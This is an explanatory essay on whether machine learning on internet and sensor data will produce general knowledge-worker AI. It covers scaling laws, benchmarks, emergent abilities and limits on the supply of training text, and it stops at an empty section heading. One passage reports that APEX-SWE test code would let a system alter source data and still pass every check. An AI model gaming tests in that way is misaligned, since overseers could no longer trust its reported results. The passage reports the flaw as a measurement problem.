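# Will machine learning on internet and sensor data produce general knowledge-worker intelligence?

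## What the claim says and what would make it true

Machine learning is the branch of artificial intelligence (AI) in which a program learns the rules for a task from examples, instead of having people write them. The largest stores of examples are the text, images, video and computer code on the internet, and the output of cameras, microphones, robots and other sensors. According to a well-known forecast, systems trained on enough of this material will, within decades, be able to do nearly all the work that people do with information. A single system with this general knowledge-worker ability would do the work of accountants, programmers, lawyers and their managers at least as well as a competent professional, without being rebuilt for each occupation.

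The forecast combines three claims, any of which could be false even if the others are true. The first is that recorded data is enough to learn the work from. That would be wrong if the most important part of a job is never recorded, as when a senior lawyer knows which client will object to a clause but has never had reason to write it down. The second is that the resulting ability will be general. Systems might instead become superb at programming, where a computer can check the answer, and stay mediocre at most other things. The third is that this will happen by a certain date, though the date is loose. The method could work in principle, but shortages of data, chips or electricity could stretch the remaining progress over a century.

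Read strictly, the claim about data means that a system learns everything it needs from recordings. Read loosely, it means that recordings supply the foundation and the system then improves through reinforcement learning, in which it attempts tasks and receives a score. Developers of the leading systems already use both methods, so only the loose reading is still worth arguing about.

### How a learning system comes to know anything

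Most current learning systems are neural networks. A neural network is a long calculation that turns an input, such as half a sentence, into an output, such as a prediction of the next word. The calculation contains adjustable numbers called parameters, and a large model has many billions of them. Training sets their values. The program makes a prediction on an example, measures the error, and shifts every parameter slightly in the direction that would have reduced it. It repeats this with further examples an enormous number of times. Engineers call the amount of arithmetic involved "compute".

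Somebody or something has to supply the right answers that a machine learning system trains on. In *I Do Not Think It Means What You Think It Means*, Microsoft's chief technology officer, Scott (2022), recalls building only supervised systems for his first decade or more in the field. To teach one of them to spot spam, people had to give it a great many emails that they had already sorted into spam and not spam, which was slow and expensive. Pretraining removes the need for this sorting. A language model takes in text as tokens, units on average somewhat shorter than a word, and is trained to predict the next one. The text itself contains the answer, so almost any web page can serve as training material.

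The claim of generality depends largely on transfer learning, in which a model that has learned to predict text applies what it has learned to other tasks. Scott gives the early example of GPT-3, a language model that OpenAI released in 2020, which turned out to be able to write computer code that did not exist in its training data. He also notes that such a model might have a superhumanly large memory of problems that other people have solved, or it might have compressed what it has seen into something that works on new problems. It would need the second ability to be much use as a general worker.

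A pretrained model on its own produces text and stops. An agent is a model that runs in a loop with tools, such as a web browser or a spreadsheet program, so it can act, receive the result and act again. A benchmark is a fixed set of test tasks with a rule for scoring them.

### Three kinds of knowledge work

Knowledge work is paid work whose inputs and outputs are mainly information and most of which a person can do at a computer. *Designing Benchmarks for Knowledge Work* (Hua, Na and colleagues, 2026) similarly defines it as labor with knowledge as both its raw material and its output. Neither definition is precise, and Scott complains that nobody has yet said clearly what cognitive work is or how to measure it. In *Knowledge-Worker Productivity* (1999), the management theorist Peter Drucker thought that knowledge workers might already make up two-fifths of the American workforce. The economists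 Dingel and Neiman later estimated that people can do 37% of US occupations entirely from home (cited in Epoch AI's *Consequences of automating remote work*). Their figure is close to Drucker's, but it counts occupations rather than workers.

Accounting is the easy case for the forecast. O*NET OnLine, the US Department of Labor's database of occupations, lists accountants' duties such as reconciling accounts, preparing adjusting journal entries and computing the taxes a client owes. Written rules govern most of this work, and it ends in a document that another accountant can check. But the list also includes inspecting cash on hand, examining inventory and interviewing workers to find out whether the books match what happened.

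Architects produce files too, including scale drawings, three-dimensional models, and contract documents for builders. But their O*NET OnLine entry, *Architects, Except Landscape and Naval*, also lists consulting clients about a building's purpose and visiting the site periodically to check whether the builders are following the plans. Of the architects in its survey, all use email daily and 61% have daily face-to-face discussions.

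Files matter least in a research manager's job. West Virginia University's *Example Career*, which draws on the same federal database, lists duties that include setting scientific goals within broad outlines from top management, hiring and evaluating researchers, reviewing projects and administering budgets. A model can fill in a budget spreadsheet, but it may take years to become clear whether the laboratory chose the right problem, and even then people will disagree.

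Drucker distinguished manual work, where the task is always given and the question is how to do it, from knowledge work, where the question that matters is what the task is. He describes a hospital whose nurses disagreed about whether their job was to care for patients or to satisfy the physicians. An accountant preparing a tax return has a task that somebody else has defined, while much of a research manager's job is defining tasks for other people. An AI system's excellent performance on tax returns is therefore little evidence of whether it could define tasks.

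### Four bars that forecasts confuse

Two people can agree on every fact about AI and still forecast very different dates because they define the milestone differently. Ajeya Cotra, a forecaster of AI progress, writes in Planned Obsolescence that for someone who expects powerful AI within a few years, changing the definition can easily double or triple the median forecast of how long it will take. Forecasts about knowledge work tend to shift between four definitions.

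The lowest bar is doing single tasks. Researchers can test this by giving a system and a professional the same assignment and having another professional judge the results blind. Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues did this at OpenAI in *GDPval* (2025), using tasks from 44 occupations written by people with an average of 14 years' experience. In October 2025, the best model they tested matched or beat the human work on 47.6% of tasks. By February 2026, a newer model had reached parity with the experts, according to Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job?* (2026).

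So AI has met this standard, at least for tasks like those in GDPval, which omit the awkward parts of knowledge work. The prompt defines the task, which Drucker thought was the most important question in knowledge work, and gives the full context. The model submits its work only once. Patwardhan and colleagues excluded work that depends on proprietary software, extensive tacit knowledge or communication between people. The median task among the 220 that OpenAI made public takes an expert 2.34 hours, according to estimates in *Joules-to-GDP* (2026).

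Scores on other benchmarks can overstate even a system's ability on a single task. Hua and colleagues reviewed the test code for 25 software tasks in the APEX-SWE benchmark. One task asks for a script that uploads a table of users to a storage service. Six automatic tests check, among other things, that the script runs and puts a non-empty file in the right place, but none compares the file's rows with the original table. In 13 of the 25 tasks, a system could alter the source data and still pass every test.

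Replacing a remote worker is much harder. An employer gives the AI what a remote contractor would get, such as a brief, a login, files and a deadline, and receives work that is usable without someone else repairing it. A system would show that it had met this standard if employers no longer cared whether a person was doing the work. The nearest existing test is the *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025), which is built from whole freelance projects. It measures the automation rate, the share of projects on which the AI's finished work is at least as good as the professional's. United Nations University's *Beyond the Hype* describes the early failures, which were often work that no contractor would have sent to a client, such as corrupt files, truncated videos, and house plans submitted with a rendering of a different house. Newer models have done better on the index. But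 because each freelance project has a brief and an end, the index doesn't test whether an AI can keep track of a changing job for months or years, as a remote employee must.

The third bar is the ability to do all knowledge work, which is general knowledge-worker ability in the full sense. A system would meet it if competent professionals still did better in hardly any occupations drawn at random, obscure ones included. No benchmark has tested this. *Joules-to-GDP* added 83 tasks from 36 more occupations to GDPval, which covered 44, bringing the total to 80 occupations. The US wage data behind GDPval cover 831 occupations, including manual ones.

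Cotra offers a different test, which is to imagine removing all the people from a sector. Tractors have multiplied what a farmer can grow, but without farmers output would fall to zero. She calls a sector's machines adequate when they can produce anything unaided. They reach parity when losing them would reduce output more than losing the people would, and supremacy when output would rise if the people left, as it would in chess. The test is a thought experiment, since no company is going to dismiss all its workers to run it. It distinguishes making workers far more productive from being able to work without them, which news reports often confuse.

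Displacement, the loss of human jobs or hours to AI, is a different kind of bar because it measures what employers do rather than what systems can do. The evidence for it is payrolls and hours worked, compared with what they would have been without AI. Displacement could come before general ability if good software lets one accountant handle the clients of two, or many years after it where the law requires a licensed human's signature or clients insist on a person. Epoch AI pointed out in February 2026 that models had caught up with the experts on GDPval while the economic effects remained muted. Its partial explanation is that when AI takes over one task, the worker moves on to whatever task now limits the output. If a model wrote better podcast questions than Epoch's staff, for example, the scarce skill would become asking good follow-up questions during the recording. The author, writing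 about his own job, expected such shifts to continue for surprisingly long, though not forever.

### Where the expectation came from

In *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Data* (2009), Google researchers Halevy, Norvig and Pereira advised their colleagues to stop looking for elegant theories of language and collect more data. The standard collection of English text had once been the Brown Corpus, a million words carefully labeled by hand. Google had since released statistics from a collection a million times larger, which Google Research's *All Our N-gram are Belong to You* puts at 1,024,908,267,229 words from public web pages. The new collection was full of spelling mistakes and broken sentences, but the three researchers thought its size more than made up for them.

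They started from the observation that speech recognition and machine translation had made more progress than simpler-looking problems such as labelling the parts of speech in a sentence. Their explanation was that parliaments publish translations and broadcasters caption programmes for their own purposes, so examples of the finished work are available "in the wild", whereas nobody labels parts of speech unless a researcher pays them to. They also thought that many problems have a threshold for how much data is enough. A program that filled holes in photographs with pieces of other photographs did poorly with thousands of pictures to draw on, but the same algorithm did quite well with millions.

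"The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Data" is the origin of the claim that recorded data is enough. Halevy and colleagues were right about unlabelled data but wrong, or at least too cautious, about how to use it. They recommended storing huge tables of word sequences and distrusted abstract representations that correspond to no word, which are the kind neural networks learn. They acknowledged that a trillion words might hold everything a program needs for some tasks, but that nobody yet knew how to extract it.

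In 2012, Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton, at the University of Toronto, entered a neural network in the ImageNet contest, in which programs sort photographs into a thousand categories. The correct category was missing from the network's top five guesses about 15% of the time, against about 26% for the runner-up. Networks of this type were decades old. The changes were mainly the supply of pictures, more than a million of them, and the use of graphics chips to do the arithmetic. People concluded that, with enough examples and compute, visual features a network learns for itself beat features that experts design. But people had labelled those pictures by hand, so the result was evidence that scale helps, and not yet that networks could learn from raw recordings. Investment followed anyway, and Scott cites an OpenAI estimate that the compute in the largest training runs grew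 300,000-fold between 2012 and 2018.

In *The Bitter Lesson*, Rich Sutton (2019), a pioneer of reinforcement learning, drew a general rule from this history. He found that in chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision, researchers had built their own understanding of the problem into their programs, which helped for a while and then stopped helping. Simpler methods that could use more computation eventually overtook those programs. In his view, the two methods that keep improving as computation grows are search, which examines huge numbers of possibilities, and learning. Since computation had been getting exponentially cheaper for decades, he concluded that these general methods would work best in the long run.

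People often cite Sutton's essay "The Bitter Lesson" in support of the forecast about knowledge workers. The essay does support the idea that general methods beat specialised ones, but it gives much weaker support for relying on recorded data. The chess program that beat Kasparov in 1997 relied on search, and the Go programs learned a good deal by playing against themselves. Near the end, Sutton asks for agents that "can discover like we can" instead of agents that contain what people have discovered, and a model trained only to predict human text looks more like the second kind. His four examples also all have a clear way to tell whether the program got it right, which a research manager's job lacks.

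### The steps from data to jobs

For the forecast to come true, several things have to happen, each depending on the ones before it. Learning to predict text has to produce broad ability, and that ability has to keep growing with scale. (Scaling laws are fitted formulas that relate a model's prediction error to its size, data and compute.) The supply of data and compute has to last long enough. Where text leaves out something that workers know, the model has to learn it from video, robot readings and screen recordings, or by trial and error through reinforcement learning. The model has to become an agent that can finish long assignments, first on tests and then on projects that a client would pay for, and it has to overcome any remaining weaknesses in memory, judgement and reliability. Forecasters date these steps by extending measured trends or asking experts. Employers then have to decide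 that the system is worth its price, and customers and regulators have to let them use it. Output and employment change only after that, and they may change in opposite directions.

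## How predicting text produces broad ability

In each step of pretraining, a program feeds the model a batch of passages. At every position in every passage, the model calculates a probability for each token that could come next, using only the tokens before it. The program then adjusts the model's parameters to make the token that actually came next slightly more probable. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) used a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens and batches of 512 passages, each 1,024 tokens long. A standard run took 250,000 steps.

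The error that the program tries to reduce is the cross-entropy loss. If the model gave probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on to the n tokens that really occurred, the loss is

L = −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln pₙ) / n

Suppose a passage reads "payment is due within thirty days" and the model has read as far as "thirty". If it gives "days" a probability of 60%, that token adds 0.51 to the sum. A probability of 1% would add 4.6, and 100% would add nothing. A model that gives all 50,257 tokens the same probability has a loss of 10.8. Because the logarithm penalizes confident mistakes heavily, a model gets the lowest loss when its probabilities match how often each continuation occurs.

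Nobody programs grammar, facts or arithmetic into this procedure, but learning them lowers the loss. After "The keys to the filing cabinet", the word "are" is more likely than "is", and a model can predict this reliably only if it connects the verb to "keys" rather than to the nearer noun, "cabinet". After "The Battle of Hastings took place in", a model predicts better if it has stored the date. The total on an invoice that lists $417 for March and $268 for April is harder to predict, because those two numbers may never have occurred together in the training text. A model can't recall the total in that case, but it can give 685 a high probability if its parameters carry out addition.

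Skill would lower the loss, but that doesn't guarantee that training will produce it. Shallow patterns also lower the loss, and they are easier to learn. A model that has learned only that invoice totals tend to have three or four digits has already removed a good part of its error in predicting them.

A user can get a text predictor to do a task by writing text whose likely continuation is the answer. In few-shot prompting, which GPT-3 made popular, the user gives a few worked examples followed by a new case, and the model continues the pattern with its parameters unchanged. One model can therefore translate, summarise and do arithmetic without being trained separately for each task.

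### How loss falls with scale

Kaplan and colleagues trained models with between 768 and 1.5 billion parameters, on between 22 million and 23 billion tokens. They found that the loss follows power laws: multiplying the parameters, the data or the compute by a given factor always multiplies the loss by the same fraction, provided that neither of the other two is in short supply. For parameters the law is

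L = (8.8 × 10¹³ / N)^0.076

where N is the number of parameters. Doubling N multiplies the loss by 0.95. The exponent is 0.095 for data and 0.050 for compute, so halving the loss through compute would take about a million times as much of it. The shape of the network hardly mattered. The improvement also carried over to books and Wikipedia, although the models had trained on web pages that Reddit users had linked to. The loss on this other text was higher by a roughly constant amount and fell in step.

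Weng (2026) points out in *Scaling Laws, Carefully* that these laws are useful mainly for deciding how to divide a compute budget between a larger model and more text. Kaplan and colleagues advised using most of the budget to enlarge the model. With ten times the compute, they would have made the model 5.5 times larger and used only 1.8 times as much data. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained over 400 models and concluded that size and data should grow at the same rate. They attributed part of the disagreement to how the earlier models were trained. Training programs make smaller adjustments to a model as a run proceeds, and Kaplan and colleagues had used the same schedule for these adjustments in every run, regardless of its length, which made short runs look less effective than they could have been.

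Hoffmann and colleagues tested their advice with the compute budget of Gopher, a model with 280 billion parameters. They spent it on Chinchilla, which had 70 billion parameters and more than four times as much training text, and Chinchilla did better on a large range of tasks. They also fitted a formula for the loss of a model with N parameters and D tokens of training text:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

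E is the loss that even a perfect predictor would have, because some text, such as the next name on a guest list, can't be reliably predicted. A/N^α is the extra loss from having a limited number of parameters, and B/D^β is the extra loss from training on a limited amount of text. The fitted constants were E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28.

Chinchilla has 70 billion parameters and was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens. Its limited size adds 406.4/(70 billion)^0.34, or 0.083, to the loss, and its limited data adds 410.7/(1.4 trillion)^0.28, or 0.163, so the formula gives a loss of about 1.94. If enough good text could be found to train it on ten times as much data, the data term would fall to 0.086 and the loss to about 1.86.

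The constants were wrong. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, recovered 240 data points from the colours and positions of dots in a published chart, and the formula with those constants fitted them badly. Hoffmann and colleagues had averaged the errors over their runs instead of summing them, which made the fitting program stop too early. They had also rounded β down from 0.2849, which matters when D is in the hundreds of billions. The new fit was E = 1.8172, A = 482.01, B = 2085.43, α = 0.3478 and β = 0.3658.

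| | Original fit | Corrected fit |
|---|---|---|
| Loss of a perfect predictor (E) | 1.690 | 1.817 |
| Added by having only 70 billion parameters | 0.083 | 0.081 |
| Added by having only 1.4 trillion tokens | 0.163 | 0.075 |
| Predicted loss | 1.94 | 1.97 |
| Predicted loss with 14 trillion tokens | 1.86 | 1.93 |

The correction cuts the benefit of ten times the data almost in half, from 0.08 to 0.04. It also raises the estimate of E by 0.13, more than either of those gains, so researchers know much less about how far models are from the limit than about how fast they are improving. The correction doesn't change the practical advice to increase parameters and data together. The new constants imply about 20 tokens per parameter, in line with Chinchilla's own design, while the old ones implied about 70. *Automated High-Precision Extraction and Forensic Verification of Data-Bearing Vector Figures*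 (2026) decoded the chart again and also found that parameters and data should grow together, though with an uncertainty more than forty times as wide as the original paper reported.

### What a small drop in loss can mean

The small drop in loss from 1.94 to 1.86 has a large effect on the probability of a whole passage, because the loss is a logarithm for each token and the differences add up. The model with the lower loss gives a typical paragraph of 100 tokens a probability more than 2,000 times higher.

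The loss is also an average, so a drop alone doesn't show which predictions improved. The model might improve slightly everywhere, raising the probability it gives the right token from 50% to 54%, and an employer might never notice. The loss would fall by about the same amount if the model stayed the same on 49 tokens out of 50 and went from 2% to 97% on the fiftieth. If those rare tokens are the totals on invoices, the model has learned to add.

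A model's distance from E, the loss of an ideal predictor of text, doesn't show how close the model is to human ability. People are poor at guessing the exact next word, so a model could outperform professionals at many tasks while its loss was still well above E. A model close to E could also still get wrong the few tokens that an accountant's work depends on.

Researchers have tried to predict test scores directly from loss, with mixed results. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study and found that scores improved smoothly and predictably on only 18 (39%). On the rest, scores jumped, fluctuated, showed no trend or got worse with scale. The ranking of two training datasets could also reverse when the researchers measured loss on a different sample of text. The 39% figure comes from one set of experiments and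 may not hold elsewhere, but the tasks included standard ones that many laboratories use.

*Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2024) traces one reason for this difficulty to how multiple-choice tests are scored. Suppose a larger model raises the probability of the right answer from 5% to 10%, and that of a tempting wrong answer from 4% to 12%. The model has become better at predicting the right answer, but its score on the question falls from one to zero because the wrong answer is now more probable. On a set of school science questions, the log-probability of the right answer rose closely with compute for about 90% of the questions. When the researchers counted only the probabilities of the listed options, this was true of just 40%.

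The link is firmer under some conditions. According to *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026), loss corresponds well to ability as long as the training data stays the same, even when the size and design of the model change. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) reports that the score a developer could reach with a given pretraining budget after further training is much more predictable than the scores of models straight out of pretraining. Both results help a laboratory plan its next model. They are less useful for predicting when a model will be able to run an audit, because no one has a scaling curve for that task.

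### The dispute over sudden abilities

*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay et al., 2022) calls an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, so that extrapolating the smaller models' scores would not have predicted it. GPT-3 models' scores on a test of short sums stayed close to zero until training compute reached about 2 × 10²² FLOP (single arithmetic operations), then rose sharply. In another test, models judge whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. The largest GPT-3 did no better than chance, and its developers suggested that the network's design or the training objective might be the cause. Google's PaLM later passed the test with a similar design and roughly eight times the compute.

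In *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023), Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo replied that the jumps come mostly from the scoring. If a model gets each digit right with probability p, it gets a whole five-digit answer right with a probability of about p⁵. As p rises steadily from 50% to 80% to 95%, the score goes from 3% to 33% to 77%. When they rescored the same GPT-3 answers by counting wrong digits, the jump became a gradual improvement. With more test questions, even the small models scored above chance. Over 92% of the claimed cases of emergence in BIG-Bench, a large collection of language tests, appeared under two scoring rules, neither of which gives partial credit. They also produced similar jumps in image-processing networks by choosing a strict enough scoring rule.

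Their explanation covers many cases, but probably not all. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) applied smooth scoring to two large exam-style benchmarks, and performance still began to improve only when the loss fell below a certain level. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) compared training runs that differed only in their random starting point, and the results clustered into successes and failures even under a smooth measure. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on the inner workings of models, concludes that the choice of metric explains some reported jumps but not others.

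For knowledge work, the cause of a jump may matter less than this dispute suggests. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) points out that people often care about the all-or-nothing score. For example, if a tax return has 100 entries and errors are independent, a system that gets 99% of entries right produces a flawless return 37% of the time, and one that gets 99.9% right does so 90% of the time. An accountant would see a tool that needs constant checking turn into one that rarely needs it, even though the underlying improvement was gradual. A forecaster could have predicted the change, but only by knowing beforehand to measure the accuracy of single entries.

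Some jumps in ability can be predicted from earlier changes inside the model. *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast* (2026) tracked 30 small language models with identical settings as they learned to continue a repeated pattern. A component that attends to the previous token formed first, and the time it formed predicted when the ability would appear, typically about 15% of the training run in advance. Researchers can use this method only if they know the mechanism behind an ability, and nobody knows the mechanism behind writing a sound legal opinion.

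### Does a text predictor only imitate?

A language model is trained to predict what people wrote, including their mistakes. If most accountants misapply a rule, a model with a lower loss will reproduce the error more faithfully. *Why I'm not afraid of superintelligent AI taking over the world*, published by Understanding AI in late 2023, argues that a physics student who has reached the frontier of the subject after 20 textbooks would not become superhuman by reading 200, because the other 180 contain little that she doesn't already know. It therefore predicts that AI performance on many tasks will level off around human level.

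Predicting text can produce broad ability because text records much more than its writers could have worked out in their heads. A laboratory report gives a melting point measured with a thermometer. A chess record gives a move that took a grandmaster half an hour to find, and the model has to predict it immediately. To predict such tokens well, a model would have to represent the substance or the position itself. A perfect predictor would contain more knowledge than any of its sources, but a real model can fall far short of perfect prediction.

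Some direct evidence suggests that models do more than copy text. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, describes work that found internal representations of intermediate states in arithmetic, circuits that manipulate symbols in stages, and neurons that do not depend on the language of the text. A system that only retrieved passages would not need these. The findings don't show how many tasks rely on such mechanisms, and a model can have a working circuit for addition and still copy its legal reasoning from its training data.

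Chess allows a cleaner test, because a computer can check every move. In *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, Shen, Li and colleagues (2026) pretrained models on human games, trained them on examples of worked-out lines of play, and then used reinforcement learning on puzzles with known solutions. On easy puzzles, reinforcement learning mostly strengthened correct moves that the models already preferred. On hard ones, it also led the models to choose correct moves they had almost never chosen, though it strengthened some wrong moves too. For the larger models, the chance of finding the solution at least once in 16 attempts hardly changed. This last result supports the sceptics, because it suggests that much of the gain came from choosing more reliably among moves the model could already produce.

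The objection that a model trained to imitate human text will level off at human ability is a reasonable concern about pretraining alone, but it is a poor guide to what a pretrained model can become. Ability has not levelled off this way in mathematics, where AI systems have now proved theorems that no human had proved. Developers built these systems by starting with text prediction and adding other methods.

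### What more pretraining still buys

In 2025 many people in the industry suspected that larger pretraining runs were no longer worthwhile. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* links this suspicion to GPT-4.5, a very large model that OpenAI released that February to widespread disappointment. Epoch AI thinks OpenAI probably used less compute to train GPT-5, which came out that summer. But GPT-5 was better than GPT-4.5 at many useful tasks, such as coding and search, because OpenAI had put more into the training that follows pretraining.

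In November 2026, OpenAI published the loss of 13 of its models, from GPT-3.5 to GPT-6.2 Astra, on some of its own code that it had kept out of training. *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (Raschka, 2026) treats the results as rare confirmation from inside a closed laboratory. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) fits two straight lines to them. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, seven times as fast. At the later rate, the typical probability of the right token rises by about 17% a year.

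This is good evidence against a plateau, at least for code. Progress on code may not be a reliable guide to progress on contracts or patient records. The faster trend also covers less than a year. Because the series plots loss against dates, it doesn't show how much of the improvement came from larger training runs and how much from better data or methods.

Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, tried to separate the effects of data and methods by pairing public training recipes from each year between 2019 and 2025 with public text collections from each of those years. Better text helped as much as a 12-fold increase in compute, and better recipes helped as much as a 3.7-fold increase. Their largest runs used 10¹⁹ FLOP, less than a fifty-thousandth of what Gopher used, so the ratio could be quite different for leading models. If it holds, the content of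 the recordings matters a great deal, and the number of tokens is only a crude measure of the supply.

Better pretraining also makes later training more productive. Across 36 combinations of pretraining and reinforcement learning, Shen and colleagues found that a chess model's pretraining loss predicted how well it would play after a given amount of reinforcement learning. Similarly, a language model with a billion parameters scored higher in mathematics and improved faster the longer it had been pretrained. As the total training budget grew, however, the best share to spend on reinforcement learning also grew, from 5% to 32% for one of the small chess models.

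In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, responded to OpenAI's figures by publishing Anthropic's loss curve. Six years after the first scaling laws, he still considers loss an excellent research tool for forecasting how strong a model will be after pretraining, but loss doesn't reflect what reinforcement learning adds, which can be a lot. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) compares two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o3, that had roughly the same pretraining loss. GPT-4o's capability score was 127 and o3's was 149, and much of the difference came from reinforcement learning.

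## Whether data and computing power can keep growing

Reducing a language model's prediction error takes more text and more computing power, and developers have increased both several-fold a year for over a decade. But the supply of human-written text is limited, and chip factories and power stations take years to build. Text or computing power could run short before AI systems can do most knowledge work.

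### How much text there is

The standard estimate of the supply comes from *Will we run out of data?* (Villalobos, Ho and colleagues, 2022). The researchers, most of them at Epoch AI, revised it heavily in 2024. They estimated that Google's index holds about 250 billion web pages, each with about 7,000 bytes of plain text. Assuming about four bytes per token and allowing for the uncertainty in every number, they calculated a total of 510 trillion tokens, though the true figure could be anywhere from 130 trillion to 2,100 trillion.

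Much of this text is too low-quality to be worth training on. From other people's filtering experiments, Villalobos and colleagues judged that developers could train on just 10% to 40% of the 510 trillion tokens (51 to 204 trillion) without losing much performance. They then multiplied this amount by up to five, because a model can learn from the same text more than once. Epoch AI's *Will we run out of data?* estimates that the effective stock, counting this repetition, is about 300 trillion tokens, with a 90% confidence interval of 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion.

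Training sets had been growing 2.4-fold a year, and the largest published ones held 10 to 15 trillion tokens in 2024. The researchers combined this trend with a projection based on compute and estimated that a single training run would use the whole stock in 2028, with an 80% chance that this would happen between 2026 and 2032. In their 2022 version, they had predicted that high-quality text would run out by 2024. Other researchers had since found that carefully filtered web pages could train better models than curated collections, and that repeating data did little harm. The forecast deserves some caution because it moved by four years in one revision, but people still rely on it. Yao (2026) gave the same range of years in *大模型竞争进入下半场*, an October article in China's *Science and Technology Daily*.

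The demand side is simple to work out. Training takes about six operations per parameter per token, so the compute for N parameters and D tokens is C = 6ND. With 20 tokens per parameter, N is D/20, and therefore

D = √(20C/6)

Epoch AI estimates that xAI's Grok 4 took about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP to train. Our World in Data, drawing on Epoch's database, gives OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra the highest estimate so far, about 9.4 × 10²⁶.

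| Training run | Compute (FLOP) | Tokens wanted | Share of a 300-trillion-token stock |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size of Grok 4 | 5 × 10²⁶ | 41 trillion | 14% |
| Size of GPT-6 Astra | 9.4 × 10²⁶ | 56 trillion | 19% |
| Largest run the stock allows | 2.7 × 10²⁸ | 300 trillion | 100% |
| Possible run around 2030 | 1 × 10²⁹ | 580 trillion | 192% |

The rule gives only the ideal amount of text for a training run of a given size. A company needs less text if it uses part of the compute for reinforcement learning, and more if it overtrains, which means training a small model on more text than the rule suggests so that the model is cheaper to run. Epoch AI calculates that modest overtraining would exhaust the stock by 2027, and that extreme overtraining would have exhausted it by 2025.

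Elon Musk has claimed that AI training has already exhausted all human data, and Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, has said that the world has reached "peak data". OpenMined's *No, AI hasn't run out of data* quotes both and rejects the idea. The table doesn't support Musk's claim either, though a training run the size of GPT-6 Astra's could already need as much good text as the low estimate of the total supply, if it used each page only once.

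### Ways to stretch the supply

The easiest way to stretch a limited supply of text is to train on it more than once. *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (Muennighoff et al., 2023) found that up to about four passes over the same text were nearly as good as fresh text, with diminishing returns after that. Adding computer code to the training text increased the supply by another factor of two.

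Chai and Xiong (2026), in *What Is a Repeated Token Worth?*, measured the cost more closely, using models of 23 million to 361 million parameters. They compared each model that read some text several times with one of the same size that read an equal number of fresh tokens. Repetition raised the loss by

ΔL = 0.0203 × z^1.07, with z = (R − 1)N/U

where R is the number of passes and U the number of different tokens. The unit is bits per byte of text. For a model that trains on 20 tokens per parameter in total, two passes add about 0.002 to the loss, four add 0.012, eight add 0.06 and sixteen add 0.29. Repeated tokens were worth half as much as fresh ones, on average, after four or five passes.

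In Chai and Xiong's fitted curves, adding compute while the amount of text stayed fixed also eventually made the model worse, whether the compute went into extra passes over the text or a larger model. In a separate test where every model had the same text, the best number of passes fell from about 15 for a model with 127 million parameters to 4 for one with 2 billion. Leading models are probably hundreds of times larger than the 2-billion-parameter model, and nobody has published the same measurements for them.

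Developers can also enlarge the model without adding text. Epoch AI calculates that with 300 trillion tokens, this could bring as much improvement as increasing compute up to a hundredfold with unlimited text, after which progress would level off. That calculation used the original Chinchilla constants, and the corrected ones give about 80-fold. The resulting model would be very large and cost more to run each time someone uses it.

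Private text is more plentiful. Villalobos and colleagues estimate that social media platforms and messaging apps each hold about a quadrillion tokens. Using all of it would postpone the shortage by only a year and a half, because demand grows so fast. It would also gravely violate users' privacy, and rival companies control different parts of it. Paying people to write is no better. Ten million people typing for eight hours a day would produce 70 trillion words a year, at a cost of hundreds of billions of dollars.

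Companies are buying small amounts of high-quality data. In July 2026, TMTPost's *AI公司，批量抢购旧书* reported that AI companies were ordering used books in batches of up to a million. At 100,000 words per book, a million books contain about 125 billion tokens, or 0.3% of what a training run the size of Grok 4 would need. The purchase makes sense only if a page from a book is worth far more than a page from the web. Yao describes a similar business, Snorkel AI, which sells training data built to specialists' standards and whose revenue rose 18-fold. For a cancer center in New York, clinical specialists wrote eight rules for sorting patient records and labeled 3,200 records to check the rules. The resulting model classified one type of tumor marker with 93% accuracy. Such data can teach the skills of a particular profession, but there will never be enough of it to replace web data in pretraining.

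### Text written by models

AI systems can produce almost unlimited text. OpenAI's systems alone were reportedly generating 100 billion words a day in 2024, or 36.5 trillion a year. But a model trained on another model's output tends to lose whatever was rare in the original data.

Suppose one web page in a million explains how to value a lighthouse for tax. If a model reproduced the web's proportions perfectly and wrote a million pages, there would be a 37% chance that none of them mentioned the rule. In that case, a second model trained only on those pages could not learn it. In a 2024 *Nature* paper, Ilia Shumailov and colleagues trained a series of models, each on the output of the one before, and found that the text became steadily more uniform and less realistic, which they called "model collapse".

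Matthias Gerstgrasser and colleagues replied that models collapse when each generation's output replaces the human text, but not when developers keep the human text and add the output to it. In their review of this research, Villalobos and colleagues think mixing the two helps to some extent, but they cite evidence that repeated training on synthetic text can bring diminishing or even negative returns. Full collapse seems unlikely in practice, since no developer has a reason to throw away its human text.

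Avoiding collapse is a low standard, however. A model's unchecked writing adds no information the model didn't already have, and it includes the model's mistakes. Synthetic text has worked best in mathematics, programming and games, where a program can reject wrong answers and so add information the model lacked. Google DeepMind's AlphaGeometry, for example, learned to solve geometry problems entirely from synthetic examples. No program can check a legal opinion in the same way, so it's much less clear how much synthetic text can help with most knowledge work.

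### How fast computing power is growing

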